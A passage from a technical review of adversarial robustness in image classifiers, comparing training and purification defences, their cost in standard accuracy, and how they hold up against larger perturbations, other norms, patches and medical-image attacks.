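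Yang and colleagues also tried dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting. Adding dropout to TRADES at β = 3 raised standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.6% to 86.4% and robust accuracy under PGD from 46.6% to 49.0%. Since a general remedy for overfitting improved both, greater robustness does not seem to require lower standard accuracy at these levels.

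Schmidt and colleagues had shown that robust accuracy can require more data than standard accuracy. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) showed that when data is scarce, robust training can also reduce standard accuracy, even if an ideal classifier would make no standard or robust errors. They explain this using linear regression, where the model predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs. When several sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, the method picks the one with the smallest norm.

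Suppose the true rule is y = x₁ + x₃, so the correct weights are (1, 0, 1). The only training example is (0, 0, 1), with the value 1. The smallest weights that fit it are (0, 0, 1), which miss the effect of x₁. Now add a second example, (1, 1, 0), also with the correct value 1. The smallest weights that fit both are (0.5, 0.5, 1). The weight on x₁ has improved, but the weight on x₂ has gone from correct to wrong.

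Whether this helps depends on the test data. If x₁² averages 1, x₂² averages 9 and the inputs are uncorrelated, the average squared error is 1 with the original weights and 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 2.5 with the new ones, so the extra data has made the model worse even though it is correct. Adversarial training likewise adds correctly labelled examples close to the training images, and fitting them can disrupt the model's predictions on other inputs. The problem disappears when there are enough examples to determine all three weights.

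On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in standard accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as they used more training images. On MNIST, by contrast, Tsipras and colleagues had found that adversarial training gave better standard accuracy than ordinary training with few images, but worse with more. A 2020 analysis by Min and colleagues, which Raghunathan and colleagues discuss, could explain both results. It found that the gap first grows and then closes as data increases if the perturbations are small, but remains even with unlimited data if they are large enough to change the true answer.

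Robust self-training, which Carmon and colleagues used with unlabelled photographs, should reduce the problem because it keeps the robust model close to an ordinary one on many extra images. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in their regression problem its standard error is never higher than the ordinary model's, and that its robust error is equally low. On CIFAR-10, they combined it with PGD training and 500,000 unlabelled images. Standard accuracy rose from 87.3% to 91.8% and robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%. Ordinary training on the same extra images gave 96.4%, so a gap of almost 5 points remained. More data may close it, but the experiment doesn't show this.

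The effect on standard accuracy also depends on what the attacker may change. For rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts, training on the worst of ten random versions of each image raised robust accuracy from 0.2% to 73.9%. Standard accuracy rose slightly too, from 94.6% to 95.0%.

### The definition of robust error

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, blame the quantity that adversarial training minimises. The usual robust error compares p(x′), the network's predicted probabilities for the changed image x′, with the correct probabilities for the original image x:

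E[ max over x′ of KL( p_true(x) ‖ p(x′) ) ]

Suppose that 90% of people would call x a cat, but only 70% would call x′ a cat. A perfect model would predict 0.9 for x and 0.7 for x′. The usual error penalises the 0.7 for differing from 0.9 when x is the original image, and the 0.9 for differing from 0.7 when x′ is the original. A model therefore gets the lowest usual error when its predictions vary less than the true probabilities, so a model that predicts the true probabilities does not count as optimally robust.

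Pang and colleagues compare the prediction for x′ with the correct probabilities for x′:

E[ max over x′ of KL( p_true(x′) ‖ p(x′) ) ]

They call this the self-consistent robust error, or SCORE. A model that predicts the true probabilities everywhere has a SCORE of zero, so the conflict disappears from the definition. Nobody knows the true probabilities for photographs, however, so training cannot minimise SCORE directly. If a true distance measure D replaces the KL divergence, the usual error still sets limits on it:

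| usual error − C | ≤ SCORE ≤ usual error + C

C is the average, over images, of the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget. Reducing the usual error down to C can also reduce SCORE. Below C, the lower limit on SCORE starts to rise again, because the model has become smoother than the true probabilities. In a one-dimensional example where C was about 0.12, SCORE began to rise when the usual error reached about that value, while the usual error kept falling. Pang and colleagues suggest this as an explanation for robust overfitting but don't claim it is conclusive.

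Replacing the KL divergence with the squared difference between the probabilities raised the standard accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10 from 81.5% to 83.5%. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack barely changed, from 49.1% to 49.4%. With PGD training, the replacement raised robust accuracy by 1 point but did not improve standard accuracy.

In tests with a million generated images, the gain was larger: a WRN-28-10 network reached a standard accuracy of 88.6%, compared with 86.0% for the earlier recipe. Much of this gain seems to come from the smaller TRADES weight, β, that Pang and colleagues also used, rather than from the new measure. With the squared difference in place, lowering β from 6 to 3 by itself raised standard accuracy from 86.6% to 88.6% without reducing robust accuracy.

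Pang and colleagues' argument applies to the training loss, not to robust accuracy as researchers measure it. That measure depends only on whether the top label is correct, so the two definitions give the same result as long as the true label stays the same within the perturbation budget. Pang and colleagues also accept that a trade-off remains in practice when data are limited.

### Attacking some training images too hard

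In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that part of the attack used in adversarial training lowers accuracy without adding robustness. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and picked out the training images closest to the decision boundary. The network classified these images correctly, but an attack of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual limit, could make it misclassify them.

They then weakened the attack on the images near the boundary during training, either to 0.8/255 or to zero. Standard accuracy improved, and robust accuracy barely changed. Weakening the attack on all the other images instead greatly reduced robustness. These results suggest that some of the loss of standard accuracy in adversarial training is not needed for robustness.

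Wang and colleagues think that full-strength attacks on these images make the decision boundary more complicated without teaching the network anything that applies to new images. They propose training the network to let its internal response change gradually with the perturbation, as long as the label stays the same. Pang and colleagues similarly think that current methods make predictions too constant.

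They also prove that, in Schmidt's problem with two Gaussian classes, training for consistent predictions on unlabelled examples can close the gap between standard and robust error if the number of those examples grows with the square root of the number of inputs. Like the earlier proof by Carmon and colleagues, this one applies to a problem in which an accurate and robust classifier exists, so it does not show whether one exists for photographs.

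## How much accuracy is lost in practice, and can the loss be reduced?

On average, an adversarially trained network's standard accuracy is 4 to 14 percentage points lower than that of a published standard network with the same architecture. Several methods reduce this loss, but most also lower robust accuracy somewhat.

### The gap across 186 models

Papers on robust classifiers rarely report how a standard classifier does on the same images. Bunzel makes this comparison in *VanillaBench* for 186 adversarially trained models from the RobustBench leaderboard. He compares them with the best or the median standard model on Papers with Code, a site that collects published results, or with a standard model of the same or a similar architecture. The table gives the average gap in standard accuracy, in percentage points.

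| Dataset and budget | Models | Best standard model | Median standard model | Same or similar architecture | Same architecture only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The best standard model often has a more powerful architecture than the robust model, so the accuracy gap between them can reflect architecture as well as adversarial training. Comparing each robust model with the best standard model available that year changes the average gaps by about 0.1 points or less, because the best standard CIFAR results date from 2019 and 2020.

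On ordinary images, the ten most robust models in each ranking are less accurate than the best standard model by 5.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, 5.7 on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, 21.2 on CIFAR-100 and 13.1 on ImageNet. These gaps are all smaller than the averages for their rankings, so the most robust models are also more accurate than average. On ImageNet, the average standard accuracy of new robust models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024.

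The main weakness of the comparison is that 94 of the 184 architecture matches are approximate. All 30 ImageNet matches are exact, but only 10 of the 38 CIFAR-100 matches are.

The CIFAR-100 average of 17.5 points also seems to contain an error. The most robust network on CIFAR-100, a WRN-70-16, has a standard accuracy of 75.13%, which Bunzel reports as 20.21 points below its approximate match. The match would then have an accuracy of 95.34%, the figure *VanillaBench* gives for the same substitute network on CIFAR-10. A standard WRN-28-10 scores only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The average of 14.0 points from exact matches is therefore more believable, although it is based on only ten models.

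Even the exact matches are not controlled experiments. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞ used extra training data, and the ImageNet references use an older training recipe that later ones improved on. Both differences probably make the gap look smaller. Some figure captions in *VanillaBench* also contradict its tables. According to one, no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% standard accuracy, but the average in the tables is 87.5%.

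Zhang and colleagues, who introduced TRADES, trained the same wide network, WRN-34-10, with and without Mądry's method of adversarial training. Its standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.3% without it and 85.5% with it, a loss of almost 10 points.

### What cleaning costs on ordinary images

A reconstruction defence does not change the classifier, but it may remove details that the classifier needs. In *DDAD*, Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025) trained a U-Net to clean CIFAR-10 images for a WRN-28-10 classifier. Standard accuracy was 94.2% when ordinary images skipped the U-Net and 85.1% when every image passed through it. The guided denoiser of Liao and colleagues, also a U-Net, had reduced accuracy by only half a point on ImageNet, but it gave no protection against an informed attacker. The DDAD U-Net also learned to remove strong random noise, which probably explains part of its larger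 loss.

When a diffusion model cleans the images, the loss of accuracy depends on how many times it cleans each one. Du and colleagues measured 95.1% accuracy on 510 CIFAR-10 images without a defence. One pass through DiffPure lowered this to 89.0%, but averaging the classifier's outputs over 50 passes raised it to 93.3%. Averaging helped much less on ImageNet, where a ResNet-50's accuracy on 100 images was 90% without cleaning, 75% after one pass and 77% with 50 passes.

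Stronger cleaning usually lowers standard accuracy more. *PurSAMERE* (2026) describes a cleaner with adjustable strength. On CIFAR-10, raising the setting from 2 to 3 lowered standard accuracy from 91.2% to 85.7% and raised robust accuracy from 48.2% to 69.1%. The robust figures were measured with BPDA, an attack that can make a cleaner seem much more robust than it is, but the loss of standard accuracy does not depend on the attack.

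### When is the robust model right more often?

A robust model makes more mistakes on ordinary images and fewer on attacked ones, so the better choice depends on how many inputs are attacked. Suppose an attack always fools the standard model. Let S be the standard model's accuracy on ordinary images, A the robust model's accuracy on the same images, and R the robust model's accuracy under attack. If a share q of all inputs is attacked, the two models are right equally often when

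(1 − q) · S = (1 − q) · A + q · R

which gives

q = (S − A) / (S − A + R)

Mądry's wide CIFAR-10 network classifies 95.2% of unaltered images correctly after standard training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained model also classifies 45.8% of attacked images correctly. If the standard model gets every attacked image wrong, the two models are equally accurate overall when about 15% of inputs are attacked (7.9 / (7.9 + 45.8)). If 1,000 of 10,000 inputs are attacked, the standard model gets about 8,570 right and the adversarially trained one about 8,320. If 2,000 are attacked, the standard model gets about 7,620 right and the adversarially trained one 7,900.

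The next table shows the same calculation for the most robust model in each of Bunzel's rankings, compared with the best standard model on the same dataset.

| Dataset and budget | Best standard model | Robust model, standard accuracy | Robust model, robust accuracy | Break-even share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.28% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 99.5% | 95.5% | 87.28% | 4% |
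| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.78% | 32% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.12% | 16% |

An adversarially trained model is right more often than a standard one only if a large enough share of inputs is attacked. Progress in adversarial training since Mądry's network has roughly halved that threshold on CIFAR-10, even against a much more accurate standard model. On CIFAR-100, the threshold is nearly a third of all inputs.

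With 50 passes per image, DiffPure lowers standard accuracy by less than 2 points, so its overall accuracy equals that of its own undefended classifier when about 4% of images are adversarial. With a single pass, the two are equal when about 12% of images are adversarial.

All these thresholds are probably somewhat too low, because robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a smaller R raises the threshold. Real attackers may also use weaker methods that fool the standard model only some of the time. In that case, R in the formula should be the difference between the two models' accuracies under the attack.

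The calculation also counts every mistake equally. If a mistake on an attacked input does k times as much harm as one on an ordinary input, the threshold becomes

q = (S − A) / (S − A + k · R)

With k = 10, the share of inputs that must be attacked for the defence to be worth using falls from 15% to 1.7% for Mądry's network and from 7% to 0.8% for the best CIFAR-10 model. This value of k might suit a system that checks identity documents, because an attacker who gets through could commit fraud, while a wrongly rejected customer can try again. But if attacks are mostly harmless pranks and k is 0.1, Mądry's network is worth using only when more than 63% of inputs are attacked.

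The share of correct answers is the wrong measure for some systems, such as those where an attacker can try several pictures and needs only one success. If each attack on the best CIFAR-10 model succeeds independently about 25% of the time, at least one of five attacks will succeed about 76% of the time, so the robust model only delays the attacker.

### Tuning the balance during training

The simplest way to recover standard accuracy is to accept less robustness. In TRADES, this means lowering β, the weight on the robustness term. For a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues found that lowering β from 6 to 1 raised standard accuracy from 84.9% to 88.6% but cut robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 56.6% to 49.1%.

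The break-even formula also applies to two robust models if R is replaced by the difference in their robust accuracies. The network with β = 6 is right more often only if at least a third of inputs are attacked. For the smaller ResNet-18, raising β from 0.1 to 1 is worthwhile once about 19% of inputs are attacked, but raising it from 2 to 5 is worthwhile only once 59% are. A high β therefore makes sense mainly when attacks are very common or unusually costly. Each new value of β also requires training another network.

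Wang and colleagues try to improve both accuracies in *Robust Alignment*, published in April 2026. Their full method, RAAT, combines weaker training attacks on images near the decision boundary with an extra loss term. It makes two altered copies of each training image, for example by cropping and flipping, and attacks both. The network's prediction for a blend of the two attacked copies then has to match the same blend of its predictions for the unattacked copies:

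L( f(λa′ + (1 − λ)b′), λf(a) + (1 − λ)f(b) )

Here a and b are the two copies, a′ and b′ are their attacked versions, and λ sets the proportions of the blend. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for one copy and 0.7 for the other, an equal blend of the attacked versions should get 0.8. The network's output should then change gradually as the image changes.

The table compares RAAT with plain PGD training, averaged over three runs. Each cell gives standard accuracy followed by robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

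| Dataset and network | PGD training | RAAT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.9% / 46.7% | 83.7% / 47.9% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 87.5% / 51.0% | 87.5% / 51.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.6% / 25.0% | 58.5% / 25.7% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 60.0% / 27.3% | 59.9% / 27.8% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 46.3% / 17.1% | 46.8% / 17.9% |
| TinyImageNet, WRN-28-10 | 47.8% / 20.0% | 49.3% / 21.3% |

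Robust accuracy improves in every row, and standard accuracy improves or stays about the same. But the gains are small, and PGD training is easy to beat. An earlier method that also trains for consistent predictions reached 83.4% standard accuracy and 47.7% robust accuracy with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and RAAT's lead over it is about the size of the variation between runs.

A second version, RAAT++, uses a different loss and often increases robustness but lowers standard accuracy. It reached 28.5% robust accuracy but only 58.3% standard accuracy with a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-100.

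The better evidence comes from adding the method to ReBAT, a stronger training recipe. On CIFAR-10, standard accuracy rose from 82.1% to 82.8% and robust accuracy from 50.7% to 51.7%. All these networks score far below the best on the leaderboard, and Wang and colleagues do not test whether the gains persist when training on millions of generated images. Extra data, such as the unlabelled photographs that Carmon and colleagues used, has improved both accuracies by much more.

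### Mixing a standard and a robust classifier

A defender can also run two finished classifiers and combine their answers. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, mix the probabilities that a standard classifier g and a robust classifier h give to each class i:

p_i = (1 − α) · g_i + α · h_i

The weight α is at least one half, because otherwise a fully confident standard classifier could always outvote the robust one.

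Suppose α is 0.6 and an attack on a picture of a cat makes the standard classifier give "dog" a probability of 1. If the robust classifier gives "cat" 0.85 and "dog" 0.10, the mixture gives "cat" 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.51 and "dog" 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.46, so the label is still correct. On an ordinary picture of a cat, the robust classifier might wrongly give "dog" 0.45 and "cat" 0.40. If the standard classifier gives "cat" a probability of 1, the mixture corrects the mistake, giving "cat" 0.64 and "dog" 0.27.

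The robust classifier's top class becomes the combined prediction if it leads by at least (1 − α)/α, which is 0.67 here. The method therefore works only if robust classifiers are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Bai and colleagues found this pattern in a range of robust models, even when they compared correct answers on attacked images with wrong answers on ordinary ones. Standard classifiers lack it because they are often extremely confident when an attack fools them.

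MixedNUTS increases this difference in confidence without any training:

1. Replace the standard classifier's probabilities with 1 for its top class and 0 for the rest, so that an attack cannot gain from making it overconfident.
2. Rescale the robust classifier's raw scores to a common range, push low scores towards zero and raise the result to a power, which stretches high scores more than low ones.
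3. Try 512 combinations of the three settings in step 2. For each, choose α so that the robust classifier still prevails on about 98.5% of the attacked images it gets right.
4. Keep the combination that lets the standard classifier correct the most mistakes on ordinary images.

An attack on a small set of images first takes one to three hours on a single graphics processor, and the search then takes less than ten seconds on a laptop. The table gives standard accuracy, then robust accuracy as measured by a version of AutoAttack adapted to the mixture.

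| Dataset | Robust classifier alone | MixedNUTS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% / 71.1% | 95.2% / 69.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.2% / 42.7% | 83.1% / 41.8% |
| ImageNet | 78.9% / 59.6% | 81.5% / 58.5% |

MixedNUTS gains more standard accuracy than it loses in robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, it gains 7.9 percentage points of standard accuracy and loses 0.9 points of robust accuracy, so it is right more often than the robust classifier alone unless more than about 90% of inputs are attacked. On CIFAR-10, that threshold is about 58%. An earlier mixing method by some of the same researchers gained 10 points of standard accuracy on CIFAR-100 but lost 4 points of robust accuracy, and it required training an extra network.

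Mixing two networks also worked better than tuning β. Bai and colleagues combined a standard network with a TRADES network trained at β = 6 and compared the mixtures with TRADES networks trained at lower values of β. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the mixtures had higher robust accuracy at the same standard accuracy. A single TRADES network as large as the two combined did no better than the smaller one, though its training schedule was probably not ideal for its size. With a mixture, the defender can also change the balance between standard and robust accuracy later by repeating the short search. However, every image has to pass through both networks, which adds at least 25% to the computation.

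### Cleaning only suspicious images

A reconstruction defence could avoid most of its accuracy loss by leaving ordinary images unchanged. In 2017, MagNet combined a detector with a step that cleans images, but it rejected the images that the detector flagged. DDAD cleans the flagged images and sends the rest straight to the classifier.

Its detector judges whole batches of about 100 images by comparing them with a batch of known ordinary images. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which in its squared form is

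MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 · E[k(x, z)]

Here x and x′ are images from one batch, z and z′ are images from the other, and k is a learned measure of how similar two images are. If the average similarity is 0.8 both within and between the batches, the result is 0. If it is 0.8 within each batch but 0.6 between them, the result is 0.4, and the detector flags the new batch.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, cleaning every image gave a standard accuracy of 85.1% and a robust accuracy of 71.8%. Cleaning only flagged batches raised standard accuracy by about 9 points, to 94.2%, but lowered robust accuracy by about 4 points, to 67.5%. The system takes only 32 seconds to process 10,000 images, but users may have to wait for a batch to fill.

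The defence depends heavily on its detector. On ImageNet, raising the detector's threshold from 0.025 to 0.030 cut robust accuracy from 53.8% to 0.5%, because attacked batches then went straight to the undefended classifier. An informed attacker should therefore try to keep a batch's discrepancy low. As written, the attack that Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues describe instead increases the discrepancy at each step, which makes the batch easier to detect. It also gives the classification loss a weight of only 0.01.

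One argument is that an attack that evades the detector would also do little harm, because a small difference between the distributions of ordinary and attacked images limits the extra errors the attack can cause. But the proof uses an exact distance between the full distributions, while the detector estimates a different distance from about 100 images.

The test on mixed batches also suggests that the attack was too weak. When 10% of the images in each batch were attacked, overall accuracy was 91.2%. Cleaning every batch would have given about 84%, so most batches must have skipped the cleaner. To reach 91.2%, the undefended classifier must have labelled at least 65% of the attacked images in those batches correctly, although a direct attack would fool it almost every time. An attacker could hide a few directly attacked images among many ordinary ones to avoid the cleaner, so the robust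 accuracy of 67.5% is probably much too high.

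## Do the defences hold against attacks and images they were not built for?

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. Robustness falls quickly when changes are larger than those used in training, and it carries over poorly to visible stickers and to attacks that change only a few pixels. Training directly on those attacks works much better. Reconstruction defences have fewer credible results of this kind, because many of the tests used attackers who did not know that the images would be reconstructed.

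### Larger perturbations

In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) trained networks to recognise the faces of ten people. They began adversarial training at a budget of 4/255 and doubled it in stages, because training directly at 16/255 made no progress. The table shows accuracy under 20-step PGD.

| Largest training budget | Unmodified | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
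| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 98.9% | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 97.5% | 85.7% | 46.6% | 5.1% |
| 8/255 | 96.2% | 88.9% | 69.4% | 9.6% |
| 16/255 | 90.6% | 83.8% | 73.6% | 36.0% |
| 32/255 | 80.9% | 74.0% | 63.8% | 43.6% |

The network trained up to 8/255 loses most of its accuracy when the attacker's budget doubles. Training at larger budgets helps, but the network in the last row loses 18 points of standard accuracy to reach 43.6% at 16/255. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports a similar decline for a robust network on Restricted ImageNet, from about 75% at 2/255 to 45% at 4/255 and 6% at 8/255.

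*DRIFT* (2025), a defence that filters its inputs, seems to cope much better, though the attacker did not know about the defence and the paper treats its figures as an upper bound. Accuracy falls only from 76.1% at a perturbation budget of 2/255 to 58.6% at 20/255. The attack was probably weak, since a tenfold increase in the budget did so little extra damage.

A defence that adjusts to each image can also do poorly against large perturbations. SSNI, a diffusion defence, uses each image to estimate how much noise to add. When *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* tested it on shop pages with smooth, visible perturbations of up to 64/255, the estimate barely changed because such perturbations look like ordinary image content. Against an attacker unaware of the defence, SSNI kept 56.7% accuracy, while a fixed noise level that was just as accurate on ordinary pages kept 75.0%.

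The choice of budget also affects which model looks best. *Adversarial Frontiers* ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models at a range of ℓ2 budgets, and 17 of them moved by at least five places. But under ℓ∞, only one pair of models swapped places above the usual budget, so a leaderboard ranking may be a fair guide to somewhat larger ℓ∞ attacks.

### Other norms

The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes. With an ℓ1 budget of 12, an attacker can change 12 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values from black to full brightness, or move every value by about 1/255. Adversarial training under ℓ∞ at 8/255 never moves a value by more than 8/255, so the network has not been trained on the few large changes that an ℓ1 attack can make.

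*Adversarial Frontiers* gives results for networks trained in different norms. These are accuracies under AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

| Norm used in training | ℓ1, 12 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ∞, 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ∞, one of the strongest networks | 11.3% | 71.1% | 67.8% |
| ℓ∞, ResNet-18 | 5.3% | 65.7% | 57.6% |
| ℓ2, ResNet-18 | 43.1% | 77.1% | 44.1% |
| ℓ1 | 52.0% | 62.2% | 35.5% |
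| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 41.3% | 58.9% | 35.5% |

The fairest comparison is between the two ResNet-18 networks, which come from the same research group. Training under ℓ2 instead of ℓ∞ raises accuracy against ℓ1 attacks by 38 points and lowers it against ℓ∞ attacks by 13.5 points. Networks trained under ℓ∞ also resist ℓ2 attacks well, where the usual perturbation budget is much tighter.

On ImageNet, two networks with almost the same ℓ∞ robustness can differ greatly in other norms. One network scored 45.2% and another 46.0% under an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, but under an ℓ1 budget of 40 they scored 8.6% and 36.0%. The networks by Singh, Croce and Hein described in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) were trained only under ℓ∞ but ranked near the top in every norm tested. Architecture or training recipe must therefore matter as well as the training norm.

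A change of norm also defeated a reconstruction defence. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L₁-based Adversarial Examples*, attacked MagNet, the autoencoder defence that rejects some images and rebuilds the rest. They used an elastic-net attack, which minimises

c · (classifier loss) + ‖δ‖₂² + β · ‖δ‖₁

Because of the last term, the attack cancels any pixel change of β or less after each step and shrinks the others by β. With β = 0.1, a change of 0.05 disappears and a change of 0.40 becomes 0.30. This leaves a small number of large changes.

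Lu and colleagues computed the attack on the undefended classifier, without using any knowledge of MagNet. MagNet had performed best in this setting, but about 90% of the attacked MNIST images and 80% of the CIFAR-10 images got past it, compared with 10% and 52% for the Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack. Carlini and Wagner had needed to know that MagNet was in use to break it.

The CIFAR-10 result is the less certain of the two. Lu and colleagues had to train their own copy of MagNet and could not reproduce its published performance. Their strongest attack also made larger changes to the images, averaging 0.81 in ℓ2 size, compared with 0.13 for Carlini–Wagner. However, a milder version averaging 0.38, below the usual limit of 0.5, still succeeded on 74.5% of images.

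### Training against several norms

To resist several norms at once, a network can train on the worst change that any of them allows:

min over θ of E[ max over p ∈ {1, 2, ∞} of max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ εₚ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

*Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lₚ-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) compares the cost of several ways to approximate this.

| Method | Attack used for each batch | Cost compared with one norm |
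| --- | --- | --- |
| MAX | The worst of three separate attacks | Nearly 3 times |
| AVG | All three attacks, averaged | Nearly 3 times |
| MSD | One attack that tries all three norms at each step | About 2 times |
| SAT | One attack in a randomly chosen norm | The same |

With seven-step attacks, MAX needs 22 pairs of passes for each weight update (21 for the attacks and one for the update itself), compared with 8 for ordinary PGD training.

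Training against several norms also involves a trade-off in accuracy. The usual measure is union accuracy, which counts an image only if the network classifies it correctly under the attacks in every norm. *RAMP* (2024) reports that training on the worst attack gives good union accuracy but lowers standard accuracy, while averaging the attacks gives good standard accuracy but lowers union accuracy. Union accuracy can't exceed the lowest score in any single norm, so it is at most 35.5% for both the three-norm network in the CIFAR-10 table and the network trained only under ℓ1.

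Training against more norms may not help much against other kinds of attack. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) scored networks on a range of unfamiliar attacks, using 100 ImageNet classes. Training against ℓ∞ attacks alone gave a score of 37.5, ℓ2 alone 50.7, and both together 50.9. Standard accuracy was 76.8% with ℓ2 alone and 68.4% with both. The joint training used twice the ℓ2 budget, which probably explains part of the drop in accuracy.

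### Stickers, glasses and patches

An adversarial patch covers a small area, but the attacker can change the pixels inside it by any amount. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) describes a printed sticker that, when placed on a table, made a classifier label a photograph of the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. Such a sticker works in many scenes, so the attacker doesn't need to know in advance what else will be in the photograph.

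Wu and colleagues took face-recognition networks trained on ℓ∞ attacks and tested them on faces wearing patterned glasses that covered 6.5% of the image. Even the best of these networks stayed below 40% accuracy under strong attacks. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, stayed below 20% and was often near zero. On stop signs with adversarial stickers, the best ℓ∞-trained network stayed below 50%, while smoothing reached about 60%. The face networks had resisted the ℓ∞ attacks they were trained on, so their low accuracy on the glasses is more likely due to the difference between the attacks than to poor training.

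They then changed the attack used in training:

1. Slide a grey rectangle across the image and find the position where it raises the loss most.
2. Run PGD on the pixels inside the rectangle.
3. Train the network on the result with the correct label.

This raised accuracy under the stop-sign attack to more than 90%. The network still recognised every unmodified stop sign and about 95% of all traffic signs, compared with 98.7% for the ordinary network. Rectangle training also worked much better than ℓ∞ training against the glasses, which are not rectangular, so the robustness extends to at least one other shape. But the stop-sign test used only 40 signs, and Wu and colleagues added all the stickers and glasses digitally.

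*Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (2020) also moves the patch to find where it does the most harm. On CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs, this training improved robustness to patches without lowering standard accuracy. The usual loss of accuracy may be smaller here because a patch leaves most of the image intact.

Defences that clean the image before classification have done worse. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) broke two that try to suppress a patch, using attacks that took the cleaning into account. The paper proposes certified training instead.

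### Blur and other natural changes

Ordinary blur can change pixels by far more than a norm budget allows. Suppose a blur replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its neighbours on either side. Where a black area meets a white one, the pixels along the edge change by a third of the full range, or 85/255, which is more than ten times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy within that budget therefore does not show how well a classifier handles blur.

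*RAMP* measures robustness to natural corruption separately, as average accuracy across five severity levels. Adversarial training can defend against natural changes if the training attack includes them, as Raghunathan and colleagues showed with rotations.

The closest test of reconstruction comes from object detection, where a model must find and label every object in a picture. Song, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Autoencoder-Based Denoising Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection*, put a small autoencoder in front of the detector YOLOv5. The noise they call adversarial is Perlin noise, a natural-looking pattern from computer graphics. They did not compute it from the detector's gradients, so it is closer to a corruption than to an attack.

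The scores below are mean average precision on 999 pictures of vehicles. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when labels are correct and boxes are well placed. The strict version requires a box to match the true one more closely than the loose version does.

| Input | Overall | Loose | Strict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.289 | 0.486 | 0.300 |
| With noise | 0.164 | 0.278 | 0.168 |
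| With noise, then cleaned | 0.170 | 0.308 | 0.160 |

Cleaning recovers only about 5% of the overall loss and makes precise placement slightly worse, probably because the autoencoder blurs fine detail. Song and colleagues do not report how cleaning affects images without noise. A gradient-based attack would be a much harder test.

### Medical images

Two studies from 2026 test the defences on medical images. Both used research datasets, so neither shows how a defence performs in a hospital.

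In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) studied a network that assesses the quality of CT scans. In scans of a plastic test object, it rates how clearly a small insert is visible and marks its position. After they trained the network on an equal mix of original and attacked images, the success rate of the Carlini–Wagner attack on the ratings fell from 52% to 7%, and the network's performance on ordinary scans did not change significantly.

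Accuracy did not fall, which is encouraging, but the robustness figure is doubtful. A Carlini–Wagner attack has no fixed limit on how much it can change an image, so it should fool an undefended network almost every time. Here it succeeded only about half the time, probably because of the network's unusual output, a single score that the researchers had to convert into four classes. They did not test PGD.

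*Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues, 2026) studies encoder-decoder networks that turn a scan into a list of codes from a fixed set. A diagnostic model can read the codes directly or classify an image rebuilt from them. The paper measures performance by AUC, the chance that a diseased scan gets a higher score than a healthy one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

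Rebuilding the image gave no protection. An attack through the whole system cut AUC from at least 0.85 to 0.013 or less on all four networks, while changing each pixel by at most one brightness step out of 255.

They then tested six defences. The next table covers five of them on MedITok, a network trained on medical images. The attack changes brightness by up to four steps and aims only to disturb the codes, without using the diagnosis.

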